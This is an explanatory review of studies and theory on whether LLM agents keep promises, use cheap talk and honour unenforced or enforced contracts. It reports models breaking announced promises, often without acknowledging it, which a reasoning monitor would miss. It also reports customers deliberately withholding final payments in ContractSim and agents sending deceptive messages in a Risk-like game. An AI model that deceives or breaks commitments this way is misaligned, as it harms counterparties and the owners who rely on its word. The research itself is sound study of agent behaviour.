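| **Weakest Link** | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; the payoff is three times the group's lowest effort minus twice one's own |

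The researchers set the promises themselves instead of having the models write them. In each scenario, they told one LLM agent what it and the others had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked what it would actually do. The scenarios covered every possible announcement by the agent and every relevant combination of announcements by the others. The researchers ran each scenario five times on each of nine models and used each model's most frequent answer.

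On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the average hardly changed with group size.

The average depends heavily on the design, so a figure above one half does not by itself show widespread dishonesty. Every announcement came up equally often, so an agent that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three two-action games and five times in six in the three six-action games, or 66.7% of the time overall. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. The lower average suggests that announcements had some influence on the models, though apparently a weak one for most of them.

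### Who gains from a broken promise

Shi and colleagues divided the deviations into four classes by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had kept its word. They assumed that all the others did what they had announced. For each class they calculated how often an agent made such a deviation when at least one was available:

| Class | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often agents took the opportunity |
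|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Gains | Not worse off | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Some of these broken promises were good for everyone. In one scenario, three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The LLM agent has announced a catch of 2, and each of the others a catch of 4. If all keep their word, they catch ten fish and get nothing. If the LLM agent catches 1 instead, it gets 1 and the others get 4 each, which is a Pareto improvement. This is a lie under the study's definition, but an owner or a partner wouldn't complain about it.

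The win-win label is accurate only if the other agents keep their promises. Suppose exactly two agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma have announced that they will volunteer. Either can withdraw and gain 1 without making anyone worse off, provided the other goes ahead. If both withdraw, everyone loses 5. Several agents can therefore harm everyone by making deviations that would each be harmless alone. The study could not observe this because it tested a single LLM agent against fixed announcements.

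The rate of 38.4% for selfish deviations may also give too favourable an impression. In Weakest Link, an agent that has promised an effort of 5 when the lowest effort among the others is 3 would get a payoff of −1 by keeping its promise. Reducing its effort to 2 would raise its payoff to 2 but harm the group, while reducing it to 3 would raise its payoff to 3 and harm nobody. An agent that chooses 3 has passed up a selfish deviation only because a better option was available. Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma are clearer tests because the selfish action is dominant and every profitable deviation harms the group, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these two games, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B took almost every opportunity to gain by breaking a promise, but Qwen3-30B never broke one in Public Goods.

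### Unmentioned breaches

Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking promises. They had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 deviations on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it). Of these explanations, 49.6% never mentioned the announcement, and another 4.3% mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. Only 16% contained words such as "lie" or "betray" or strategic reasoning about the deviation.

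The researchers conclude that most models break promises without expressing awareness of doing so, and that the main problem is unreflective payoff maximisation rather than deliberate deception. But explanations that didn't acknowledge the deviation were a majority for only four of the nine models. They made up 89% of the total for GPT-5-nano and 85% for GPT-5-mini, but 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B.

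A model's failure to mention its promise is also weak evidence about what it took into account. The prompt displayed the announcement and asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model could have considered the promise and left it out. Some providers, including OpenAI, also filter the reasoning that outsiders can read. Still, anyone who monitors agents by searching their reasoning for talk of deception would miss many of these breaches.

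### Assigned and chosen promises

Because the researchers assigned the announcements, every model faced the same scenarios, which makes the comparison between models fair. But an assigned announcement differs from an ordinary promise, because the agent did not decide to make it, could not choose one it meant to keep, and gained nothing from making it. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to abandon assigned commitments would probably abandon their own as well.

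That inference could be wrong in either direction. An agent free to choose its own promise could announce that it will order the expensive dish, then keep its word every time without being more cooperative. It could also make a promise to mislead, which would be worse than anything this experiment allowed. But if models try to stay consistent with what they have said, promises they wrote themselves might bind them more strongly.

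The study also had no condition without announcements, so it does not measure whether promises made the models more cooperative. It does show that several models, when told to maximise their payout, gave little or no weight to a promise that conflicted with that goal. They behaved as if c were close to zero.

### One-word messages in a stag hunt

Talk greatly increased cooperation in an experiment from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Four LLM agents, each based on a different model, played a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10. An agent that hunted a hare always got 3, and an agent that hunted the stag got 0 if anyone else chose the hare. Without communication, the agents never hunted the stag. When each could send the group one non-binding word before acting, they hunted it 96.7% of the time. In groups of two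 pairs of related models, communication raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

The word "stag" made up 73% of messages in the successful rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they didn't name an action. This fits Farrell and Rabin's view that a shared language makes babbling unlikely.

Aumann's objection does not apply to these payoffs, because an agent that intends to hunt a hare gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by persuading them to hunt the stag. Clark and colleagues found that people nearly always kept their word in a game of this type. The jump from 0% to 96.7% therefore shows that LLM agents can use a message to coordinate when none of them would gain by lying, but it is little evidence of what they would do in games where lying could benefit one of them.

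Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication in a public goods game with costly punishment, played over several rounds. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but cut the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. They attribute the loss to exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns each contributed token in full to its contributor, so contributing costs nothing. They tested newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on this easier game and not on the stag hunt.

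### One dishonest agent

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) adds an adversary to the four-model stag hunt. "Byzantine" is a computing term for a participant that fails or misbehaves in arbitrary ways. The adversary was a script that replaced one of the LLM agents and always sent the word "stag" but hunted a hare. Without the adversary, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With it, the figure was 0%, which the rules guarantee because a successful hunt needs all four.

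The response of the remaining LLM agents is more informative. The table shows how often they hunted the stag:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No adversary** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| **One adversary** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| **Two adversaries** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| **One that hunts a hare half the time** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

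Almost all of them believed the messages at first, and more than half stopped hunting the stag after one betrayal. The rest kept hunting it although they earned nothing by it. Whether they stopped depended mostly on the model. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, after four failures, Qwen still described words such as "Together" and "pledge" in its explanation as possible signs of growing trust.

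El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax" on more cooperative models. But continuing to hunt the stag with a partner that never hunts it looks more like a failure to learn from the partner's actions than a sacrifice for the group, since it benefits nobody, including the other honest agents.

The adversary also had no selfish reason to lie, since it would have earned the same 3 points a round by announcing that it would hunt a hare. The version that hunted the stag half the time earned only 2.64. A self-interested agent would not behave this way in this game, so the experiment mainly represents sabotage or malfunction. But with Aumann's payoffs, a player that intends to play safe earns more if its lie succeeds, so ordinary selfish agents would probably tell such lies too.

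El Mir and colleagues also varied which messages the agents could see, with no adversary present. When they told each agent that it could see only its two neighbours' messages, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without saying so, all four hunted in every round. They infer that agents lose confidence when they know that some promises are hidden from them. But in the first prompt they also asked the agents whether it was "safe to cooperate", and in the second they left out the number of players and the past actions of those whose messages were hidden. Even when every agent could see every message, groups succeeded in only 70% of rounds with the first prompt and in 100% with the second, so the wording probably accounts for part of the difference.

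## Unenforced agreements over many rounds

Many agreements take weeks to carry out, and usually one party pays or delivers first and then depends on the other. Suppose a supplier's agent promises a customer's agent ten reports. Each report costs 1 to produce, is worth 2 to the customer and sells for 1.5, so each side gains 0.5 per report. If the customer pays the full 15 in advance, the supplier can deliver nothing and gain 15 instead of 5. If the customer pays only after the tenth report, it can keep reports worth 20 and pay nothing.

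Small instalments reduce this temptation. Suppose the customer pays for one report at a time, in advance, and stops for good as soon as a report fails to arrive. The supplier then does best to deliver nine reports and keep the tenth payment without delivering the report, for a total of 9 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 6. Breaching earlier would lose it the profit on later reports, so a breach now gains it at most 1 over delivering all ten. The customer still gets 9 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 3, and together they secure 9 of the possible 10. If the customer paid after each report instead, it would move last and would be tempted to withhold payment.

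The threat to stop trading has no force once the tenth and last report is delivered. The customer would therefore refuse to pay for that report, and by backward induction the whole deal fails. In practice, the arrangement can still work if the parties expect more business afterwards, or if each believes the other will perform until someone breaches.

### The hold-up problem

Going first is riskier still when the work is of little use to anyone else. Suppose a supplier must spend 6 to adapt a system to one customer, who values the result at 10, and they have verbally agreed on a price of 8. Once the supplier has spent the 6, the customer can offer less than 8. The supplier can't sell the adapted system elsewhere, so any positive price is better for it than walking away. If they split the 10 evenly, the supplier receives 5 and loses 1. A supplier that foresees this won't do the work, and the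 joint gain of 4 is lost.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can prevent a deal even if the customer would always pay something, because a supplier that fears a lower price may not invest. Paying 6 in advance would protect the supplier, but the customer would then have to trust it to do the work. An enforced price also helps if the contract can describe the work precisely enough.

### How ContractSim works

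Sajja and colleagues study unenforced contracts in a test called ContractSim, which has separate stages for negotiating a contract and carrying it out. In the negotiation stage, a customer and a caterer exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The customer knows its budget of $200 and how much it values each dish, and the caterer knows what its ingredients cost and how often they go missing. Their contract must state a price for each dish, the quantities for each delivery and the amount of each payment. Without a contract, the caterer earns nothing and the customer keeps its $200.

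The performance stage lasts 11 weeks. In odd weeks the customer chooses how much to pay, and in even weeks the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes, so the customer moves first and last. There are no refunds, and the agents can't talk to each other after signing, so neither can demand a better price once the other has spent money. This rules out hold-up in the strict sense, but each agent still depends on the other to perform.

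Since the researchers treat a contract as a constraint on joint behaviour, they judge compliance for a pair of strategies, which must meet the terms with a probability of at least 95%. The allowance is necessary because even a careful caterer may lose ingredients on the way. They then define three scripted players:

- The rational complier earns as much as it can within the contract, whatever its partner does.
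- The rational exploiter does whatever pays best against a partner that always complies. In this game an exploiting caterer delivers nothing, and an exploiting customer pays nothing.
- The conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees its partner breach, and then stops performing for good. This is grim trigger applied within a single contract.

### One catering contract

The following contract is one of several that the researchers generated by computer for the performance tests. The caterer owes two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in each of the five production weeks, at $10, $5 and $3 a dish. The customer values the dishes at $20, $10 and $5, so each delivery is worth $70 to it.

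| Week | Payment due | Total paid | Value of dishes received so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62 | $62 | $0 |
| 3 | $68 | $130 | $70 |
| 5 | $12 | $142 | $140 |
| 7 | $31 | $173 | $210 |
| 9 | $1 | $174 | $280 |
| 11 | $6 | $180 | $350 |

If both comply, the customer gains 350 − 180 = $170. Ignoring losses and spoilage, the ingredients for one delivery cost $24 at average prices, so the caterer earns 180 − 5 × 24 = $60.

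After the payment in week 3, however, the caterer earns more by stopping. It has received $130 and spent $24, so it is $106 ahead. The four remaining deliveries would cost it $96 and bring in only $50. If it stops, the customer has paid $130 for dishes it values at $70 and would have been better off without a contract.

The contract's remedies don't prevent this. They allow the caterer to carry one missed delivery of this size over to the next production week. The customer deducts the delivery's $36 value from the next payment, but that payment is only $12, so the customer recovers at most $12. A second missed delivery in a row counts as a breach and entitles the customer to stop paying, but by then it has only $38 left to withhold.

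The early payments are large, probably because the caterer starts with just $40 to buy ingredients. The algorithm that chose the terms searched for a high total gain, assuming both sides would comply, so the search did not reward terms that protected the customer from a caterer that took the money and stopped.

The customer is itself tempted not to pay in week 11, when it has received all the dishes and still owes $6, because the caterer can no longer respond.

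Sajja and colleagues point out that an agent might also deter a breach before signing, by refusing to deal with a partner whose plans it can foresee. This would protect the customer, who would reject a caterer expected to stop after one delivery. It would not protect the caterer from losing its last $6, because a caterer that foresaw the loss would still expect to earn $54 and so would sign. Neither kind of deterrence therefore prevents small, late breaches.

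The prospect of further contracts can close this gap. If the agents expect to sign more contracts like this one and would never deal again after a breach, the grim-trigger condition applies to each contract as a single round. The customer gains 176 by withholding the last payment and 170 by complying, so it pays in full if the probability of another contract is at least (176 − 170)/176, or about 0.03. The caterer's threshold is (106 − 60)/106, or about 0.43.

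### Quality of the negotiated contracts

Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate in all nine pairings of customer and caterer. They used six versions of the catering game, which differed in the amount of uncertainty, the caterer's starting capital and the customer's valuations. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement.

Reaching agreement did not guarantee a joint gain. In 15.1% of the contracts, at least one side could expect to be worse off than with no deal, even if both sides complied as far as they could. These bad deals were concentrated in the versions with high uncertainty, where ingredient prices vary and a caterer that pays for six units may receive only three. Results there were as follows:

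| Version of the game | Pairings whose contracts benefited both sides on average |
|---|---|
| High uncertainty, low valuations and capital | 3 of 9 |
| High uncertainty, high valuations and capital | 7 of 9 |
| The other four versions | 9 of 9 |

The models did not add clauses for missed deliveries, such as the carry-over and deduction clauses in the contract above, although such clauses can raise both sides' expected payoffs. When the researchers suggested these clauses, the models added them, but the contracts were hardly more likely to be fulfilled.

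A simple negotiating algorithm did better in the uncertain versions. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and makes random changes to its partner's last offer until the result meets the target. But the comparison favours the algorithm, because the researchers ran it under many settings and kept only its best reliable contracts, whereas the result for each pair of models is an average of three negotiations. The comparison still shows that agents could have found mutually beneficial contracts without revealing their private information.

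### Breaches against a compliant partner

To test performance separately, the researchers gave models 180 generated contracts and had them play against the scripted players. The table shows how often each model breached first against a conditional complier, along with its average payoff. The customer's payoff includes its starting budget.

| Model | Breached first as customer | Payoff as customer | Breached first as caterer | Profit as caterer |
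|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| *Scripted conditional complier* | 0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had received all the dishes and then withheld the final payment. It complied in 83% of the weeks when it owed a payment and the caterer had not yet breached. In one game, Claude as caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. The contract above creates the same incentive much earlier.

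These two kinds of breach affect welfare differently. When the customer withholds the last payment, they keep money the caterer would have received, but the total for the two is unchanged because the dishes have already arrived. A missed delivery reduces the total, since the dishes are worth much more to the customer than their ingredients cost. A breach rate therefore doesn't measure the share of the joint gain that was lost. The table gives only the tested model's payoffs.

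When an exploiter breached first, the models breached in return in at least 89.5% of the games where they had the chance. Some were slow to do so, and Claude lost an average of $19.60 as a caterer by buying ingredients for customers that never paid.

### Whether the contracts were too hard to keep

A caterer might breach because it has run out of ingredients or cash. To test this, Sajja and colleagues varied the probability that a well-planned strategy could fulfil the contract, from about 55% to 95%. The models breached about as often under easy contracts as under hard ones. Adding clauses that forgive some missed deliveries also made little difference.

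A simpler check is the scripted player, which breached first in only 2.8% of games as a caterer under the same contracts. Difficulty is unlikely to explain customers' breaches anyway, because paying an agreed sum takes no planning beyond staying within the budget.

The models differed in ways the overall result doesn't show. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and classify each first breach. Among caterers, it labelled 89% of Claude Opus 5's breaches as deliberate, but only 28% of Gemini's. About two-thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, in which it meant to comply but lacked what it needed. Among customers, at least 89% of each model's classified breaches were deliberate and none was a planning failure. These labels come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

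### The effect of the instructions

Each agent's prompt made maximising its own payoff the priority and ruled out refunds and renegotiation. The main version gave no indication of future dealings. Under those instructions, a customer should withhold the last payment whenever one is due. The 90% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore close to what following the prompt would produce, while Claude usually paid money that its instructions gave it no reason to pay. The experiment is good evidence that an unenforced contract does not reliably restrain these models when it conflicts with an assigned goal. It is weaker evidence of how they would act for an owner who wanted to maximise profit but also expected them to honour contracts.

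The agents also had not made the promises they broke. Each began the performance stage with a finished contract and a statement that the agent had negotiated it, so the doubts about assigned promises in one-shot games apply here too.

Sajja and colleagues then tried adding a sentence to the prompt. One version told agents to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. Another told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. No further contracts followed, so the second version tests how the models respond to being told they might lose contracts, not what they would learn from losing them.

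Customers' payoffs fell too, mostly because they paid money they would otherwise have withheld, so most of their loss went to the caterers. Caterers' profits also fell, to well below those of the scripted complier, which kept the same contracts at lower cost. To be sure of delivering, the models may have bought too many spare ingredients.

Even the story around the game seems to affect the models' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the most difficult catering game as a contract for hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as one for hosting AI models, with sums multiplied by 1,000, but changed nothing else. They describe the models' behaviour as qualitatively consistent across the three settings, but Claude's rate of breaching first, averaged over both roles and all partners, rose from 32.0% in catering to 43.8% in cleaning and 56.7% in AI hosting. Gemini's rate stayed between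 23% and 27%.

### Talk in other repeated games

Two studies of repeated games found that unenforced talk raised joint payoffs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between agents based on four small open models. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which cooperating is always best for both agents. Letting each agent send one sentence before every round raised the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round, depending on the game, on a scale of 0 to 5. It also raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points.

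The main measure was how often agents changed their action from one round to the next, which fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether agents did what their messages announced, so an agent that promised to cooperate and defected every time would count as perfectly stable. Without messages, most agents based on two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, switched between cooperating and defecting every round, even where cooperating was always better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting erratic play rather than from building trust. The other two models changed far less.

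In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents buy materials for private projects from a shared supply. They can exchange up to five messages each, and then both buy at once. If they ask for more of any material than there is, neither earns anything. The researchers divided the joint reward by the highest possible one and compared rounds with and without talk:

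| Conflict between the agents' best plans | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talk helps here partly because the rules can make agreements self-enforcing. If the agreed purchases use up a material that both agents need, an agent that takes more than its share leaves both with nothing. In ContractSim, by contrast, a promise to make the last payment is not self-enforcing.

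Even so, the agents fell short of the best result, although each model could solve the same allocation problems alone when it had all the information. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to failures of joint planning. Some pairs stuck to an early proposal or settled for an equal split when an unequal one would have earned more in total. Others lost track of who had committed to what as the conversation went on. An agent can therefore break an agreement by mistake rather than for gain, and a penalty for breach would do little to prevent such mistakes.

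### Agreements among rivals

Keeping agreements is harder to justify when only one party can win. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a board game modelled on *Risk*, in which four players with secret objectives fight over territory. They can negotiate in private and promise support or peace, but nothing enforces these deals. The researchers compared people with LLM agents from the same starting positions:

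| Player | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 41.5% |
| Mix of six models | 70.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 44.6% |

The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than LLM agents, but the difference is statistically significant only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between people and the mixed group could easily be chance (p = 0.43). An agent that keeps more of its agreements is evidently not always more honest about its plans. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the mixed group but sent deceptive messages in more of its negotiations (31.2% compared with 20.2%, judged from the agents' private reasoning).

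Negotiation clearly helped the individual player. In a larger set of games, agents from the mixed group won 22.2% of the time when they could negotiate and 12.3% when O'Neill and colleagues barred them from negotiating. Agents prompted to deceive when necessary won 32.7%. These figures don't measure joint welfare, because each game has one winner and raising one player's chances lowers those of the others.

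*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that negotiate while doing other work. Each agent has to rebuild a program by its own deadline without seeing the source code, and all of them need time on the same machine. Before each turn they bid with credits, exchange private messages and vote on the order and length of the slots. The same agents go on to further tasks and remember earlier dealings, so reputations can form. The study covers eight models and more than 1,500 records of agents at work.

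Some agents gave up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier deal. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". This behaviour required memory across tasks and appeared mainly in recent frontier models, while older and smaller models relied on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first. The example shows that a model can keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage without an enforcer, but it doesn't show how often models will do so.

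Keeping promises does not always raise welfare. Kumar and colleagues also saw agents form exclusive alliances and honor them. A member gave a slot to its ally, and another agent that had made a similar request under similar conditions had to wait.

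## Enforced payments between agents

A contract can leave both agents free to defect and still remove the reason to do so, if an outside enforcer moves money between them afterwards. Suppose A and B sign such a contract for a single round of the base Prisoner's Dilemma. If exactly one of them defects, the enforcer takes 1.5 from the defector and gives it to the other:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
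|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now strictly dominant for both agents, so both cooperate and nobody pays anything. A transfer like this one, which depends on what the players do, is called a side payment. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same payment to introduce its model of contracts between learning agents. In CoopEval, LLM agents propose their own contracts with side payments.

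### The smallest payment that works

If the payment is t and B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by cooperating in both cases when t is greater than 1. When t is exactly 1, A is indifferent whatever B does, and all four outcomes are Nash equilibria.

The two conditions coincide only because of the payoffs in this game. In general, t must exceed both the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector. If it exceeds only the gain, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

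A fine of 1.5 for every defection would deter the agents just as well as a side payment, but after a breach the money would leave the pair instead of compensating the agent that kept its word.

### Accepting the contract

The contract needs the consent of both agents. Suppose that someone has put it on the table, that A and B each accept or refuse without seeing the other's answer, and that it takes effect only if both accept. To solve this larger game, start at the end. With the contract in force, both cooperate and get 2. Without it, both defect and get 1. The choice between accepting and refusing therefore has these payoffs:

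| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to accept, and also for both to refuse, because if B refuses, A's answer makes no difference. Subgame perfection does not rule out the equilibrium in which both refuse, since the agents behave rationally at every later point.

Mutual refusal is fragile, though. Accepting never leaves A worse off, and it brings A 1 more if B accepts, so even a slight chance that B will accept gives A a reason to accept. The problem disappears if the agents answer in turn. Once A has accepted, B gets 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so B accepts too. A can foresee this, so it accepts.

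### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase made a general case for bargaining of this sort in 1960. In a standard illustration, smoke from a steel mill dirties a laundry's washing. Suppose a filter would cost the mill 100 and save the laundry 150. If the mill has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between 100 and 150 to install the filter. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the mill will still install the filter, but at its own expense, because that costs less than compensating the laundry.

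The argument assumes that the parties are rational, property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, add that everyone must know everyone's payoffs. A favour between two AI agents can have the same structure as the filter example. If the favour lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, any payment from B to A between 1 and 2 leaves both better off.

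Private information can block such a deal. Suppose B values the favour at 2 and makes a single offer. The favour costs A either 0.2 or 1.4, with equal probability, and only A knows which. If B offers 1.4, A accepts in both cases and B gains 0.6. If B offers 0.2, A accepts only half the time, but B's expected gain is 0.9. B therefore makes the low offer, and half the time A refuses, even though the favour is worth more to B than it costs A. As *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) points out, a victim of pollution with complete information can work out the smallest payment that will change the polluter's behaviour, but this reasoning fails when payoffs are private.

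### Promises to pay without consent

Even with complete information and perfect enforcement, bargaining can fail when both agents have something to sell. Jackson and Wilkie studied a two-stage game. In the first stage, the players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another. The payments can depend on the actions all players take later, and a promise binds without the recipient's acceptance. In the second stage, the players see the promises and choose their actions.

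They illustrate the problem with another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents can each contribute one unit to a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second 3, but contributing a unit costs 5. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, it gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as withholding whatever the partner does, and both can end with 2. But if B makes this promise, A can do better with a different one. It can offer B 1.1 for each unit contributed by *either* agent, which partly cancels B's reward to A. Taking both promises into account, the payoffs are:

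| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A withholds** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does best by withholding, whatever B does. B's best reply is to contribute, since 0.1 is better than nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

B has the same opportunity. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome of a two-player game can be an equilibrium only if each player gets at least what it could secure by being the only one to make promises. Here that amount is 3 for each player, and no outcome gives the players a total of 6. In the equilibria that do exist, the players choose their promises at random, and the outcome is inefficient.

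Whether unilateral promises fail in a particular Prisoner's Dilemma depends on its payoffs. In the public goods game, A can buy B's contribution for just over 1, the amount B loses by contributing alone, and then gain 2 by withholding its own. In the base game, an agent loses 1 by cooperating alone and gains only 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An agent that buys its partner's cooperation and then defects ends with slightly less than 3 − 1 = 2, so it gains nothing over mutual cooperation. By Jackson and Wilkie's conditions, mutual cooperation with 2 each is the only outcome that definite promises can support in the base game. Mutual defection is ruled out because an agent that expected it could buy its partner's cooperation and raise its own payoff from 1 to nearly 2. But if the lone defector's payoff were 3.5 instead of 3, each agent could secure almost 2.5 by buying its partner's cooperation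 and defecting, and cooperation would fail as it does in the public goods game.

Promises can also destroy a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The best outcome for the pair is for the first driver to swerve while the second goes straight, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 2. If only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. Now suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second doesn't. Swerving alone would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than crashing, so it will certainly go straight and the second has to swerve. The 20 is never paid, and the first driver gains 1, but the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

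### Consent to the offers

A right to refuse payments helps only if agents can use it after seeing what others have offered. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows this with the same payoffs as the public goods game. If each agent must decide which payments it will accept when it announces its own offers, cooperation still fails. A can refuse everything B offers while promising B 1.5 for contributing alone. B is already committed to accepting, so A ends with 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

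The result changes when acceptance can depend on the offers. Each agent then accepts only if the other makes exactly the expected offer. Otherwise it refuses, and both withhold their contributions. A therefore gains nothing from a manipulative promise. Yamada proves that the agents can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that each agent gets at least as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. A version of this result holds even if no agent may promise more than it earns in that outcome.

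Geffner and colleagues analyse a similar safeguard, in which any player can cancel all promises before the game begins. They consider this unrealistic in general, because it lets players nullify other players' binding commitments. It's more realistic for agents that use a shared contract system, where a contract has no effect unless every party signs it.

### Commitments in small steps

Their own proposal does not use cancellation. In each round, the players add binding promises, and each player can add at most a small fixed amount for any outcome. The promises are public and can transfer payoff to another player or destroy it. The players then vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the process ends and the players choose their actions with all the promises made so far in force.

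This can produce cooperation in the public goods game. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and in each round each agent promises to destroy another 0.5 of its own payoff if it alone withholds. After five rounds, withholding alone gives an agent 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual contribution. The agents then stop adding promises, and both contribute.

Neither agent can gain by cheating at any point in the process. To buy B's contribution while withholding its own, A would have to promise more than 1, but it can add only 0.5 in a round. B sees the attempt and votes to stop. Mutual withholding is still an equilibrium, so both withhold, and A gets at most 0 instead of 2. The promises destroy payoff instead of transferring it, because a large payment to a lone contributor would make contributing alone attractive and weaken the threat of mutual withholding.

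Geffner and colleagues prove that the method works in nearly all finite games. Except in some degenerate cases, it can start from any Nash equilibrium and support every division of the maximum total payoff that leaves each player strictly better off than in that equilibrium. But it doesn't guarantee that players will reach such a division. If each expects the other to stop the process immediately, they stay at the original equilibrium. They may also disagree about how to share the gain, so Geffner and colleagues suggest an equal split as a default.

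### More than two agents

Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable when three or more agents make promises. As Yamada summarises them, every outcome with the highest total payoff is then attainable even without consent, if there is no limit on what agents can promise. With more agents, though, one may in practice prefer to stay out of the negotiations and benefit from what the others agree to do. In Okada's *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (2018), players decide in each round whether to take part. If anyone stays out, the players negotiate again in the next round, with the existing contract in force. When the chance that talks break off is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins at once.

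Some agents may be unable to contract directly with those whose actions affect them. In *Contractual Chains*, players are linked in a network, and only linked players can sign contracts with each other. If the network connects everyone, there is a procedure for forming and cancelling contracts in sequence that has nearly efficient equilibria in any game. The paper assumes that everyone can verify actions and that an outside party enforces the transfers.

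Contracts also get larger as the number of agents increases. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible combinations of actions, and a fully general contract needs a set of payments for each one. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), each payment depends only on its sender and receiver, and ten agents form 90 such ordered pairs. The paper also gives agents a way to learn suitable payments without knowing one another's payoffs, whereas most earlier theory assumes they know them.

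### Contracts in longer games

Christoffersen and colleagues extend side payments to Markov games, which are played over many steps. At each step the agents observe the current state, such as the positions of cars on a road, and choose their actions. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state.

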